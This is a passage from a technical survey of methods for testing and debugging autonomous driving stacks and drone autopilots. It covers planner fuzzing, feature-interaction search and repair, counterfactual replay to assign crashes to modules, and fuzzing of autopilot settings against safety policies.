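Removing the distance raised PlanFuzz's average time to find a vulnerability from 46 to 208 seconds, but most of that increase came from one vulnerability, in Apollo's blocked-lane rule. The average for the other eight rose from 32 to 74 seconds. Removing the condition raised the overall average to 165 seconds. A general-purpose fuzzer without either part found none of the nine in 24 hours. These tests all began with seeds that had already led PlanFuzz to a vulnerability, so a search through thousands of untried seeds would take longer.

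### Whether stopping is the safer error

A developer might accept many needless stops to prevent one crash, because a needless stop wastes time but a crash can kill someone. This argument is sound when the software cannot determine whether the car fits through a gap. The car should then slow down, and stop if the uncertainty remains.

The argument is weaker for a car that brakes hard on a clear road, or that stops and does not move again. The driver behind may not react in time, and a car that stops on a motorway exit or outside a fire station endangers people who were not part of the original risk. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo car that got stuck beside traffic cones that were not blocking the road. Remote staff intervened twice and made matters worse, and other drivers had to pass in the oncoming lane. The cause is not public, but the car's display showed its surroundings correctly,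 so Wan and colleagues suspect the planner.

Only one of the nine vulnerabilities looks like a coding mistake. The other eight come from cautious limits or rules, and Wan and colleagues concede that loosening them may make the car less safe. They suggest a buffer that shrinks at low speed but did not test one. Their experiments show that these particular stops were needless, but not that a smaller buffer would be better overall. To find out, a tester would have to count both needless stops and collisions with each buffer, using object positions with realistic errors.

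### What a test of isolated code can miss

PlanFuzz is fast because it runs the planning code without simulating a drive. From a suitable seed, it found each vulnerability in less than three minutes on average, less time than AV-Fuzzer needed for one drive. Its feedback is also more precise because it can measure that a lane is 9 centimetres from counting as blocked, while an immobility oracle in a whole-stack test could detect only that the car is stuck.

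PlanFuzz's inputs may be unrealistic. It gives the planner the exact position and size of every object, whereas a real perception module might miss a low box, or place its edge a few centimetres further out in the next scan, so that the lane becomes free again. The planner's decisions also have no effect on the next input, so a stop that would last a tenth of a second on the road looks the same as a permanent one.

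Wan and colleagues therefore tested three of the nine vulnerabilities on complete driving stacks in simulation. Autoware stopped about 10 metres before the boxes and was still there half an hour later. Apollo stayed at an empty junction because of two parked bicycles, and in the third test it gave up its lane change.

They also placed a cardboard box and a bin outside a 3.5-metre lane in a car park, then drove a real car between them by hand while recording its lidar data. When they ran Autoware's perception and planning software on the recordings, it detected both objects and decided to stop in every frame. This is good evidence that perception can produce the input needed to trigger at least this vulnerability.

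The nine vulnerabilities are module errors because the fault is in planning alone. PlanFuzz deliberately excludes perception errors, so it can't find conflicts between the two modules. For example, suppose a lane is 3 metres wide with a box touching each edge, and perception draws each box 10 centimetres too large as a precaution. Planning's buffer alone would leave 2.2 metres, and perception's alone would leave 2.8 metres. Together they leave only 2 metres, and the car stops. Either module would pass a test by itself, because neither margin alone stops the car.

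### Functions that compete for the brake

In the planners above, one program makes the driving decisions, but other systems have several driving functions that each send commands to the brake, throttle or steering. Cruise control may command acceleration to keep up with the car ahead while pedestrian protection commands full braking. Software engineers call such functions features, and call it a feature interaction when one changes the behaviour of another. An interaction that makes the car unsafe is a module conflict of the competing form.

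In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) tested two versions of SafeDrive, a system from the Luxembourg company IEE. SafeDrive's four functions are cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection, and emergency braking for other obstacles. At each moment, an integration component selects which function's command goes to the brake, the throttle and the steering, and the two versions use different rules for this choice.

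Both versions were executable models, which engineers build before they write the final software. The researchers connected them to a simulator with one car ahead, one pedestrian and one traffic sign. Their search method, FITEST, varies the starting positions and speeds, the pedestrian's direction and the density of the fog.

FITEST has a separate objective for every pair of a branch in the integration component's code and a safety requirement. There are five requirements: the car must not hit a pedestrian or another car, must stop at stop signs, must obey the speed limit and must keep a safe distance. Each requirement belongs to one function. The score for an objective is

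- B + 2 if the test has not yet run the branch,
- U + 1 if it has run the branch, but the component has not unsafely overridden the responsible function,
- F if it has done both.

B, U and F measure how far the test is from running the branch, causing an unsafe override and breaking the requirement, respectively. FITEST scales each distance to a value between 0 and 1. An override is unsafe if the component brakes less, or accelerates more, than the function commanded.

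Suppose pedestrian protection commands 80% braking, but the component passes on emergency braking's command of 40%. This is an unsafe override, so the score now depends on the distance x to the pedestrian, which FITEST scales as x/(x + 1). The score is 0.75 if the car passes 3 metres from the pedestrian, 0.5 if it passes at 1 metre, and zero if it hits the pedestrian.

FITEST looks for a separate test for each objective, whereas an ordinary search would combine the objectives into one score or look for a compromise between them. In every generation, it keeps the test closest to each remaining objective, and it drops an objective once a test scores zero on it. The number of tests per generation therefore tends to shrink, which saves time because one simulation can take minutes.

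Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran FITEST 20 times on each version, for 12 hours each time, and compared it with the same search using simpler objectives:

| Objectives | Failures in SafeDrive1 | Failures in SafeDrive2 |
|---|---|---|
| Branches, overrides and requirements | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Branches and requirements | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Branches only | 0.4 | 1.8 |

The numbers are averages per run. All three searches ran every branch of the integration component, so full code coverage again did not show that a test was thorough.

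A failure counted only if the whole system broke a requirement and the responsible function, running alone in the same scenario, did not. This is a sensible way to rule out a fault inside one function, but it doesn't quite prove that the override caused the failure, because the car may also approach the pedestrian at a different speed without the other three functions. IEE's engineers looked at four randomly chosen failures and agreed that interactions had caused all of them. They had not known about any of the four and saw ways to fix them. The rules are confidential.

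The needless stops in Apollo and Autoware cast doubt on FITEST's assumption that harder braking is always safer. None of the five requirements forbids a needless stop, and the simulation had no car behind SafeDrive that could hit it. An integration component that always chose the hardest braking might therefore do very well in this test and still be unusable on a road.

### Repairing the integration rules

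Engineers usually write integration rules by hand, as an ordered list of conditions. *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2020) gives a simplified example. One rule activates cruise control if the car is slower than the one ahead, and a later rule activates traffic sign recognition if the car is speeding near a sign. If the car is doing 55 km/h near a 50 km/h sign and the car ahead is doing 70, the first rule applies, so the system never reaches the second and the car speeds up. Swapping the two rules fixes this. A rule can also have the wrong threshold, so that pedestrian protection takes over only when the car is too close to stop.

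The repair method, ARIEL, starts with faulty rules and a set of simulated tests, some of which fail. It identifies the rule that was active at each failure and gives more weight to severe failures, such as high-speed collisions. It then changes a suspicious rule's threshold or operator, or moves the rule up or down the list, and runs the tests again. ARIEL keeps partial repairs and builds on them until every test passes.

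This took an average of five hours for one industrial system and eleven for the other. The best of the simpler repair methods succeeded in at most 12 of 20 runs. The engineers found the repairs understandable and said they could not have worked them out from their own knowledge. IEE's engineers had seen how to fix four failures in the earlier study, but fixing several failures without causing new ones is harder than fixing one.

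A repair that passes every test can still fail in traffic situations the tests do not cover. ARIEL also uses the same five safety requirements as before, so the tests would not penalise a repair that made the car brake more often than necessary.

### Settling a conflict during the drive

Since no test covers every situation, some researchers add software that corrects commands while the vehicle is moving. *REDriver* (2024) checks a planned trajectory against a set of rules and repairs it before the control module receives it. It can also correct simpler commands, for instance by switching on the fog lights. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) describes a layer between cruise control and the vehicle that can block, delay or insert commands. Neither system is designed to choose between two functions that issue conflicting commands.

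Systems usually choose between conflicting functions by fixed priority, following one and ignoring the other. In *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023) object that both functions may be important. In their example, a drone carrying an organ to a hospital runs low on battery. One function is meant to land the drone at once, and the other is meant to get the organ to the patient in time.

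Their method relaxes both requirements just enough for the drone to meet them, within limits the user sets for each. In the experiment, the drone normally had to land when the battery fell below 40%. The method could lower this threshold to 20% but could not relax the delivery deadline. A solver predicts the drone's movement and looks for the actions that need the smallest total relaxation. If no solution exists within the limits, the system picks one function's command instead.

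Chu and colleagues tested the method on simulated PX4 drones in 25 random delivery scenarios and 25 in which a drone had to avoid both a pursuer and the edge of its permitted area. On average, the method satisfied the two requirements together better than a fixed priority between them did. The scoring partly explains this result, because it gives higher scores to compromises, which the method is designed to produce.

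In some pursuit scenarios, the drone could no longer avoid crossing the boundary, and the method violated even the relaxed requirement. Chu and colleagues had expected the method to guarantee the minimum requirements more reliably than a fixed priority, but their results did not support this.

They also advise against using the method for functions such as emergency braking, where even a small compromise is unacceptable. The solver's speed is another obstacle. It took 0.28 seconds on average, fast enough for a drone controller that updated twice a second, but a car travelling at 15 metres a second covers more than four metres while it runs.

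## Replay experiments that trace a failure to a module

When a stack crashes in a simulator, a tester can run a counterfactual test by repeating the scenario with one module's output corrected. If the crash disappears, it depended on that module's mistakes. FusED's best-sensor rerun does this for sensor fusion, and later researchers extended the idea to the other modules.

*A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) found only 15 papers from January 2015 to February 2025 on locating, explaining and repairing faults after a test has failed. Fuzzers produce hundreds of failures, and tracing each one by hand, as DriveFuzz's developers did, is slow. Wan and colleagues (2024), who studied the causes of driving violations, report that an experienced member of their team commonly needed half a day or a whole day to understand one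 recorded drive.

A tester can check whether an object in the scene, such as a parked van, mattered by removing it and seeing whether the car still crashes. To check whether a message inside the stack mattered, the tester has to replace it with the one that a faultless module would have sent. Deleting the message doesn't work, because another module needs it as input. Suppose a car hits a cyclist and the tester deletes all of perception's messages. If planning then treats the road as empty, the car hits the cyclist again, even if perception had caused the original crash. If planning stops the car because it receives no messages, the crash disappears, even if perception had worked perfectly. Either result shows only how planning handles missing data.

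### Narrowing a crash to one message

Wan and colleagues take most of their replacements, which they call idealised substitutes, from the simulator. Its ground truth can replace perception and localisation. The other road users follow a script, so the simulator can also supply perfect predictions. To replace control, the simulator moves the car exactly along the planned trajectory.

Planning has no substitute. Wan and colleagues know of no planner that is guaranteed to find the best trajectory in the time available, and a developer who had one would not need to test the old one. Their method therefore identifies planning faults by elimination:

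1. Replace the output of every module except planning. If the violation still happens, blame planning.
2. Otherwise, replace perception, prediction, control and localisation one at a time. Blame the first module whose replacement prevents the violation.
3. Look for the message from the blamed module that a developer should examine first.

For modules other than planning, the method reports the last message at which switching to correct output would still prevent the violation. It finds this message by binary search, which halves the range of candidates with each rerun. A module that runs 10 times a second sends 600 to 1,200 messages in a drive of one to two minutes, so ten or eleven reruns are enough.

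For planning, the method reports the first trajectory that breaks a driving rule. The last trajectory before a crash would be less informative, because the car may already be too close to the obstacle for any safe trajectory to exist.

Because of timing differences, a rerun never contains exactly the same messages as the original drive. Wan and colleagues therefore match messages by the car's position, speed and acceleration, each rounded to a fixed step. With a step of 0.2 metres, messages sent when the car was at 3 and 3.1 metres count as equivalent if the speeds and accelerations also match.

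They tested the method on Apollo 7.0 with eight real bugs. They reconstructed six from Apollo's 9,711 merged code changes and took the other two from PlanFuzz. The method identified the right module and a message affected by the bug in all eight cases. It took 17.2 minutes for the one perception bug and 2.2 to 3.8 minutes for each of the seven planning bugs, which need few reruns. For the blocked-lane flaw that PlanFuzz had found, Wan and colleagues then compared the code that ran in a failed planning step with the code from a successful one. This narrowed about 400,000 lines to 53, which included the faulty check.

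The perfect score on real bugs is weaker evidence than it looks, because a program that always blamed planning would have been right in seven of the eight cases. The injected faults are a better test because they cover all five modules. The method again named the right module every time. It missed the faulty message only for one of the five control faults, where the message it reported was less than a second away from a faulty one.

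However, each injected case had a fault in only one module, and the method assumes the same of every violation. Wan and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that Waymo's cars had driven up to 18,000 miles between disengagements, which occur when a human takes over or the system gives up control. From this they infer that a given bug has less than a 1 in 18,000 chance of appearing in any one mile, so two independent bugs would coincide in fewer than one mile in 324 million.

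The calculation holds only if faults are independent. But heavy rain can disturb perception and control at once, and an error in one module can cause an error in the next. The calculation is therefore of little use for estimating how common module conflicts are.

### Changing the scene and the settings

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) searches for a small change to the scene that prevents the crash, and then for a small change to the stack's settings that does the same. This avoids the need for a perfect substitute.

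In one ROCAS example, the driving program LAV stopped the car without warning in a roundabout, where a driver behind might have hit it. ROCAS tried changes to the surroundings, such as the positions, speeds and colours of other vehicles, prioritising objects close to and in front of the car. When ROCAS removed a red truck, the car drove on. Part of the truck had looked like a red traffic light, which raised LAV's braking score to about 0.2, above the braking threshold of 0.1. When the researchers raised the threshold to 0.5, the car passed the truck without stopping.

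ROCAS has to keep each changed drive close to the original until shortly before the accident. Otherwise it could prevent almost any crash by stopping the traffic or never letting the car set off.

Apollo has 1,114 settings, too many to search blindly. ROCAS therefore compares the messages from the crash with those from the changed scene that ended safely. Messages differ slightly even between two identical runs, so ROCAS looks for a sudden jump in the difference. It works backwards from the control module and selects the module where this jump appeared first. Searching only that module's settings cut the number of candidates by 85.8% on average. A search through all the modules found nothing in 12 hours.

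Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 accidents from earlier research, counting emergency stops as accidents. They sorted them into 12 types, seven from Apollo 7.0 and five from LAV. ROCAS found a setting responsible for the accidents in ten of the types, which include 137 of the 144 accidents. Three types account for 116 of these accidents, so the number of types better indicates the range of accidents ROCAS can explain. The other two types were collisions with vehicles coming from the side or behind, and collisions with kerbs or plants when the car had no valid route. Apollo and LAV had no function for handling these situations, so no setting could have helped.

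One of the ten types resembles the blocked-lane flaw that PlanFuzz found. Apollo stopped behind two stationary vehicles although it had room to pass between them. Moving one vehicle five centimetres let the car through, and so did reducing the planning module's side buffer from 0.6 to 0.2 metres.

If changing a setting prevents a crash, the original value wasn't necessarily wrong. In another LAV accident, the car stopped for a traffic light meant for a different road. ROCAS prevented the stop by raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. At that setting, the car would also drive through a red light on its own road unless the program's confidence that it should brake was at least 90%.

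Feng and colleagues checked for side effects in 200 further drives, and every changed setting led to more completed journeys than the original setting. But these drives were slight variations on the original ones, so the test favours settings that suit those scenes. The team describes ROCAS as an aid for tuning settings and leaves the repair of the underlying fault to developers.

### Working from a recording alone

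Both methods need a scenario that a simulator can rerun. After an incident on the road, engineers may have only the messages the vehicle recorded. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) gives this as the reason for diagnosing faults in heavy-vehicle software without a rerun.

The tool *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) first cuts the recording of an accident down to the part that could have led to it. It divides the recording into frames of 0.08 seconds and groups neighbouring frames in which the driving situation stays the same. It discards a group if more than 80% of its frames are irrelevant, for example because the car is on an open road with no other vehicle nearby. In 110 simulated accidents with Apollo 7.0, this step removed 62% of the frames and kept 94% of those that mattered for the diagnosis.

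ACAV then looks for causal events, which are errors that could have contributed to the crash. It has no simulator to supply the correct predictions, but the later part of the recording shows where the other vehicles actually went. For each critical frame, ACAV compares the car's plan with those movements:

- If prediction marked the other vehicle as one to ignore, ACAV reports a wrong priority.
- If the plan avoids the vehicle's predicted path but crosses its actual one, ACAV reports a wrong trajectory prediction.
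- If the predictions were right and the plan still leads to a collision, ACAV reports a planning error, either in a decision such as overtaking or in the planned speed.
- If the plan was safe but the car did not follow it, ACAV reports that the car was out of control, for instance because it skidded.

The tool found causal events in 103 of the 110 accidents. The other seven were minor scrapes. The tool reported 264 events: 51 wrong trajectories, 26 wrong priorities, 67 errors in planned speed, 17 bad decisions and 103 cases of lost control. Every accident took place in rain or snow, which is why the tool reported lost control in all 103.

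A list like this doesn't show which events the crash depended on. In one recording, Apollo failed to predict a vehicle's path and overtook another vehicle near a junction. By the time it predicted the path correctly and decided to give way, it was driving at 39 km/h with less than 14 metres left to stop. ACAV reported prediction errors, the decision to overtake and skidding. With the braking assumed earlier, a car at that speed needs about ten metres to stop, so Apollo might have stopped in time on a dry road, which a rerun could test.

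Sun and colleagues also injected eight kinds of fault into Apollo and recorded 1,206 accidents. When an accident included several events, they treated one as the main cause if it lasted much longer than the others. By this rule, ACAV correctly identified the cause in 96.4% of the accidents with a prediction fault and 85.7% of those with a planning fault.

The method was wrong in 142 cases, and in 105 of these it had found several closely related events. For example, one fault made Apollo overtake any vehicle near it. Overtaking requires more speed, and in 15 accidents the car also lost control on the wet or snowy road. The planning fault came first, but how long each event lasted doesn't show which led to the other.

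*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses AI language models to work out the order of events. Its tool, HINT, turns a recording from Apollo 9.0 into a description of the traffic scene. The models then suggest which module is at fault and check each suggestion against the recorded messages. They must classify each odd output as the source of the failure, a result of wrong input, a reaction to another module's error or a coincidence.

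HINT identified the right module for eight of nine real bugs, but for only three when the models were given the raw numbers without a description of the scene. It was more accurate than ACAV, which focuses on collisions, whereas these bugs also caused traffic violations and unfinished journeys. In one case, a faulty filter in the prediction module discarded good predictions for nearby vehicles, so Apollo predicted that an almost stationary vehicle would get in its way and stayed behind it instead of overtaking. Nine bugs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that HINT assumes a single dominant faulty module and may oversimplify failures that spread through several.

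### Searching for failures of a chosen module

*MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order of the methods described so far by choosing a module first and then searching for crashes that this module alone causes. It calls a crash module-induced if the chosen module made an error in the half second before the crash and no other module did.

This definition requires an oracle for every module, and the oracles have to allow for bad input. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) distinguishes a primary error, which a module makes by itself, from a propagated error, which wrong input triggers. MoDitector tries to count only primary errors:

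- For perception, it compares the boxes around detected objects with the true boxes.
- For prediction, it shifts each object's true path by perception's error and compares the predicted path with the result.
- For planning, it checks whether the planned trajectory hits any object where the stack itself predicted that object would be.
- For control, it compares the car's next position and speed with the planned ones.

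Suppose perception places a van one metre too far to the left, and prediction then forecasts a path that is also one metre too far left. The forecast is correct for the input that prediction received, so MoDitector counts this as a perception error only.

The perception oracle has an odd feature. Wang and colleagues define the error as

δ = 1 − (1/N) Σ ((D − d_n)/D) × overlap_n,

where N is the number of detected objects, D is the range of perception and d_n is the distance to object n. The overlap is 1 if the detected box matches the true one exactly. A value of δ above 0.5 counts as an error. Suppose D is 50 metres and perception detects three objects perfectly, one at 5 metres and two at 45. The weights are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, with an average of 0.37, so δ is 0.63 and flawless detection counts as an error. An object that perception misses altogether does not enter the sum at all. If the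 program follows the printed formula, it will sometimes blame perception wrongly and sometimes clear it wrongly.

Before building their fuzzer, Wang and colleagues applied these oracles to crashes that two existing fuzzers caused in Pylot, an open-source driving stack. The two fuzzers, AV-Fuzzer and BehAVExplor, each ran for six hours. BehAVExplor rewards scenarios that make the ego vehicle behave in new ways.

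| Module that alone made an error | AV-Fuzzer | BehAVExplor |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 9 | 6 |
| Prediction | 17 | 57 |
| Planning | 23 | 9 |
| Control | 2 | 3 |
| No single module | 47 | 190 |
| Total crashes | 98 | 265 |

The oracles could not assign 48% of AV-Fuzzer's crashes or 72% of BehAVExplor's to a single module. Typically, several modules had made errors before the collision. This is the most direct evidence so far that crashes in a driving stack often involve more than one module, but it doesn't show that conflicts between modules caused these crashes, because two modules can make errors in the same half second when only one of the errors contributes to the crash.

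MoDitector's search rewards scenarios in which the chosen module's error is large, the average error of the other modules is small, and the car comes close to a collision. Wang and colleagues ran it for three hours on each of four driving tasks: joining a motorway, leaving a motorway, turning left at a junction, and turning right at a junction. They compared it with AV-Fuzzer, BehAVExplor and random testing. The table shows totals across the four tasks, averaged over three repetitions.

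| Chosen module | Crashes MoDitector found | Best of the other methods | Share prevented in a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 55.3 | 18.3 | 89.2% |
| Prediction | 75.3 | 25.3 | 89.3% |
| Planning | 71.7 | 34.3 | 100% |
| Control | 14.3 | 7.0 | 100% |

MoDitector found two to three times as many module-induced crashes as the best alternative. Much of this gain came from the reward for errors in the chosen module. Without it, prediction crashes fell from 75.3 to 33. Control crashes were rare, probably because Pylot's controller is a simple, well-understood type and changes in traffic have little effect on it.

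The last column comes from a counterfactual test in which Wang and colleagues reran each crash and corrected the blamed module, starting at its first error in the final half second. For perception and prediction, they used the true positions and paths, and nearly nine in ten crashes no longer happened. This is good evidence that most of these crashes depended on the blamed module.

The 100% result for planning and control is much weaker evidence, because the "correct" output for both was to brake immediately, which also prevents many crashes that begin with a perception error. Showing that planning was at fault would have required a planner that drove normally and still avoided the collision. Wan and colleagues' elimination test is more convincing here because it keeps the original planner and gives it perfect information.

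The half-second window is also too short to include some errors that cause crashes. A car at 15 metres a second covers 7.5 metres in that time but needs 18.75 metres to stop. If perception misses a stationary van until the car is ten metres away and then detects it correctly, the car can no longer avoid the crash, but the error that caused it happened before the window began. In HINT's collection of bugs, up to five seconds passed between the faulty behaviour and the failure.

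### How often a module error leads to a failure

Wang and colleagues' other preliminary experiment started instead with 100 drives that had ended safely. They added random errors to the output of one module and counted how many drives now failed, doing this three times for each size of error. For perception, they enlarged, shrank or shifted the boxes around objects. For prediction and planning, they moved the points that make up the paths.

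| Module | Size of error | Drives that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 10% | 3% |
| Perception | 20% | 4% |
| Perception | 50% | 19% |
| Prediction | 0.1 metres | 1% |
| Prediction | 0.5 metres | 17% |
| Prediction | 1 metre | 45% |
| Planning | 0.1 metres | 3% |
| Planning | 0.2 metres | 15% |
| Planning | 0.5 metres | 31% |

(The paper prints an average of 6% for perception errors of 20%, but its three runs average 4%.)

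Like most fusion faults, small errors rarely do harm, partly because a later message may correct the mistake before the car has moved much. This is a good reason not to rely on tests of single modules, since most of the wrong boxes they find will be harmless. But the percentages apply to random errors, which partly cancel out from one message to the next. A misaligned sensor shifts every box in the same direction, so an error of the same size could be more dangerous.

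The results also cast doubt on how MoDitector attributes crashes to modules. Its prediction oracle reports an error when predictions are off by more than 0.1 metres, with distant objects given less weight. Errors of about that size made only 1% of drives fail. If a crash depended entirely on planning but prediction was slightly off at the time, MoDitector would therefore not assign it to a single module. Some of the 47 and 190 unassigned crashes are probably of this kind. Rerunning them with each module corrected in turn would show how many, and Wang and colleagues suggest that some would have one decisive module.

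### When two modules contribute

Correcting one module at a time gives a clear answer if only one module's error matters, but it can mislead if two do. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary van, and planning aims to stop two metres behind it. Perception reports the van as 1.5 metres further away than it is, and control stops the car one metre beyond the planned point. The errors add up to 2.5 metres, so the car hits the van.

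If the tester corrects perception, only control's one-metre error remains and the car stops a metre short of the van. If the tester corrects control instead, the car stops half a metre short, so neither error alone would have caused the crash.

Suppose the errors are larger, at 3 metres for perception and 2.5 metres for control. Correcting only one module leaves an error of at least 2.5 metres, which is more than the two-metre gap, so the car still hits the van. It stops safely only if the tester corrects both modules.

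| Modules corrected | Errors of 1.5 and 1 metres | Errors of 3 and 2.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| None | Crash | Crash |
| Perception | Stops 1 metre short | Crash |
| Control | Stops 0.5 metres short | Crash |
| Both | Stops 2 metres short | Stops 2 metres short |

With the smaller errors, perception and control are both causes in the counterfactual sense, because removing either error would have prevented the crash. With the larger errors, they are causes only in the sense that each error was enough to produce the crash alone, so removing just one would not have prevented it.

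Wan and colleagues' method would give a misleading answer in the first case and none in the second. With the smaller errors, it would correct perception first and stop once the crash disappeared, so the perception team would get the bug report and nobody would look at control. If it corrected control first, it would identify control as the cause instead. With the larger errors, it would rule out planning, because the car stops safely when every other module is correct. It would then correct the remaining modules one by one, but the car would crash each time, so the method would not identify any of them. MoDitector would put both crashes in its "no single module" group, provided that both errors were present in the last half second.

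Changing settings can also mislead testers about where a failure began. If planning aimed to stop six metres behind the van, neither crash would happen, so a tester who found that setting first might blame planning, although it had made no error. The larger gap might still be the most practical repair, because it would also protect the car from other small errors. The best place to make a repair is therefore not always where the failure began. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* cites a study of 221 bugs in robot software in which failures often involved several communicating components, even when developers could fix the bug in a single file.

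Mismatched assumptions cause a further problem, because the "correct" message depends on which module's assumption the tester adopts. In the earlier example, perception publishes the position of a truck's centre, but planning treats it as the position of the rear end. If a substitute for perception publishes the true centre, the car still crashes and the experiment traces the failure to planning, but if it publishes the true rear end, the car doesn't crash and the experiment traces the failure to perception.

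A tester can handle the two-error cases by correcting different combinations of modules. Wan and colleagues have substitutes for four modules, which gives 16 combinations, including the original drive with no corrections. A run in Wang and colleagues' experiments took about three minutes, so testing all 16 once would take less than an hour, though flaky scenarios would need several rounds. The results would show the smallest groups of modules whose correction prevents the crash. In the first case, correcting either perception or control would be enough, while in the second, both would need to be corrected.

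## Experiments on drone settings and flight modes

ROCAS starts from a known accident and searches a driving stack's settings for one that prevents it. Researchers who fuzz drones usually start instead with an aircraft that flies well and look for settings, commands or moments that make it fail.

An autopilot, the program that controls a drone's flight, suits this kind of search partly because it has many settings. *PGFUZZ* (Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, 2021) reports 579 in PX4 1.9 and 1,140 in version 4.0.3 of ArduPilot, the other widely used open-source autopilot. Developers publish the permitted ranges in files that a program can read. Operators can change many settings by radio during a flight, so a fuzzer can too, using ordinary commands.

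The simulator also runs the real flight code and simulates only the aircraft, its sensors and the air around it. A basic flight needs no camera images, which are hard to simulate well. RoboFuzz altered the messages that reach PX4, but most drone fuzzers change its settings instead.

### Instability as feedback

A drone's autopilot uses a chain of controllers. The position controller compares the drone's position with its target and calculates a target velocity. The velocity controller turns this into a target acceleration, and a third controller turns that into commands for the motors. Each controller has settings, called gains, that determine how strongly it reacts to a difference between the target and actual values.

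In 2019, Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *RVFUZZER*, used the gap between target and actual state as feedback:

deviation(t) = (1/w) ∫ |r(s) − x(s)| ds, from s = t to s = t + w.

Here r is the target state, x is the actual state and w is the length of a time window, so the deviation is the average gap between r and x during the window. If a drone should hover at 20 metres but swings up and down by an average of 3 metres from that height, its deviation is 3 metres. RVFuzzer reports instability if the deviation exceeds a threshold. A brief wobble hardly changes the average. A second check catches a drone that follows its targets closely when those targets stray from the mission.

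RVFuzzer uses binary search to find the limit of a setting's safe range in fewer flights. The search relies on the assumption that if one value makes the drone unstable, more extreme values will too. For example, if a gain has a default of 4 and a maximum of 20, the fuzzer first flies a test mission at 12, halfway between them. If the drone is unstable at 12, the fuzzer tries 8, and if that flight is stable, it tries 10. RVFuzzer then repeats the search with the other settings at their lowest, default and highest safe values, and with wind or sharp turns.

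RVFuzzer found 89 bugs in ArduPilot 3.5 and PX4 1.8, 87 of them new. In 63 cases, the autopilot accepted a dangerous value outside the documented range, which is easy to fix by enforcing the range. In the other 26, the documented range itself included dangerous values, so someone has to work out a better one. Developers had confirmed eight of the bugs and patched seven when the paper appeared.

### From a written rule to a distance

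A drone that flies smoothly can still open its parachute at the wrong moment or fail to start a failsafe, an automatic response to a fault such as a lost radio signal. PGFuzz looks for such failures by checking the drone's behavior against written safety policies.

Kim and colleagues took 56 policies from the documentation and code comments of the autopilots ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi. Finding the policies and writing them as formulas took two researchers 13.4 hours in total, much less than the two weeks per system that RoboFuzz's rules took.

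One ArduPilot policy states that the parachute may open only if the motors are armed, the drone is not in one of the acrobatic modes FLIP and ACRO, it is not climbing, and it is above a minimum altitude. As a formula, this becomes:

always: parachute open → (armed) and (mode ≠ FLIP or ACRO) and (ALT_t ≤ ALT_t−1) and (ALT_t > ALT_min).

ALT_t is the altitude now and ALT_t−1 is the altitude one step earlier. To break the policy, the drone must open its parachute while at least one of the four conditions is false. PGFuzz gives each part of such a violation a number, which is positive if that part is present:

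- P1 is 1 if the parachute is open and −1 if it is closed.
- P2 is 1 if the motors are not armed and −1 if they are.
- P3 is 1 in FLIP or ACRO mode and −1 in any other.
- P4 is (ALT_t − ALT_t−1)/ALT_t, which is positive if the drone is climbing.
- P5 is (ALT_min − ALT_t)/ALT_min, which is positive if the drone is too low.

The distance to a violation is then

D = −min(P1, max(P2, P3, P4, P5)).

D uses a maximum because one false condition is enough to break the policy, and a minimum because the parachute must also be open. A negative D means the drone has broken the policy. The table shows three steps of a search with a minimum altitude of 100 metres. P2 and P3 stay at −1 throughout.

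| Step | Altitude | Parachute | P4 | P5 | D | Next input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95 m | Closed | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | Increase throttle |
| 5 | 104 m | Closed | 0.05 | −0.04 | 1 | Open parachute |
| 6 | 106 m | Open | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.02 | None |

Just before step 3, the fuzzer had already sent a command to open the parachute, but ArduPilot rejected it because the drone was too low. At step 6, ArduPilot opened the parachute on command, although the drone was still climbing. It had checked the altitude properly but not the other three conditions.

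D stays at 1 while the parachute is closed, so it would have been poor feedback on its own. PGFuzz therefore also tracks the individual numbers. Increasing the throttle raised P4, so the fuzzer stored that input to reuse the next time it picks the throttle. It also leaves out inputs that can't affect any policy, which cut ArduPilot's 1,140 settings to 209.

In 48 hours, PGFuzz found 156 new bugs: 103 in ArduPilot 4.0.3, 36 in PX4 1.9 and 17 in Paparazzi 5.16. Developers acknowledged 106 and had patched nine by publication. The total overstates how much the policies mattered, because 90 of the bugs crashed the flight software and a crash oracle would also have detected them. Wrong or unchecked ranges for settings accounted for 125 of the 156 bugs.

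The remaining 31 bugs involved features that were missing or did not work properly. In some flight modes, for instance, PX4 did not start its failsafe after losing the satellite signal. Of all 156 bugs, 24 appeared only when the fuzzer combined two or three kinds of input, such as a setting and a command.

### Settings that are safe only in some combinations

RVFuzzer's binary search can skip dangerous values. In *Control Parameters Considered Harmful*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2021) tried it on an ArduPilot setting, 0 by default, for the position of a motion sensor. The first test, at −2.5, was stable, so the search moved to lower values and put the lower limit at −4.7. But some values between −1 and 0 made the drone unstable.

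A larger problem is that a value may be safe or dangerous depending on the other settings. Many of an autopilot's controllers use three gains. The first, P, multiplies the current error, I multiplies the error accumulated over time, and D multiplies the rate at which the error is changing. For a simple model of such a controller, the Routh–Hurwitz criterion from stability theory requires P + a₁, D + a₂ and I all to be positive, and

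(P + a₁)(D + a₂) > I,

where a₁ and a₂ are constants that depend on the aircraft.

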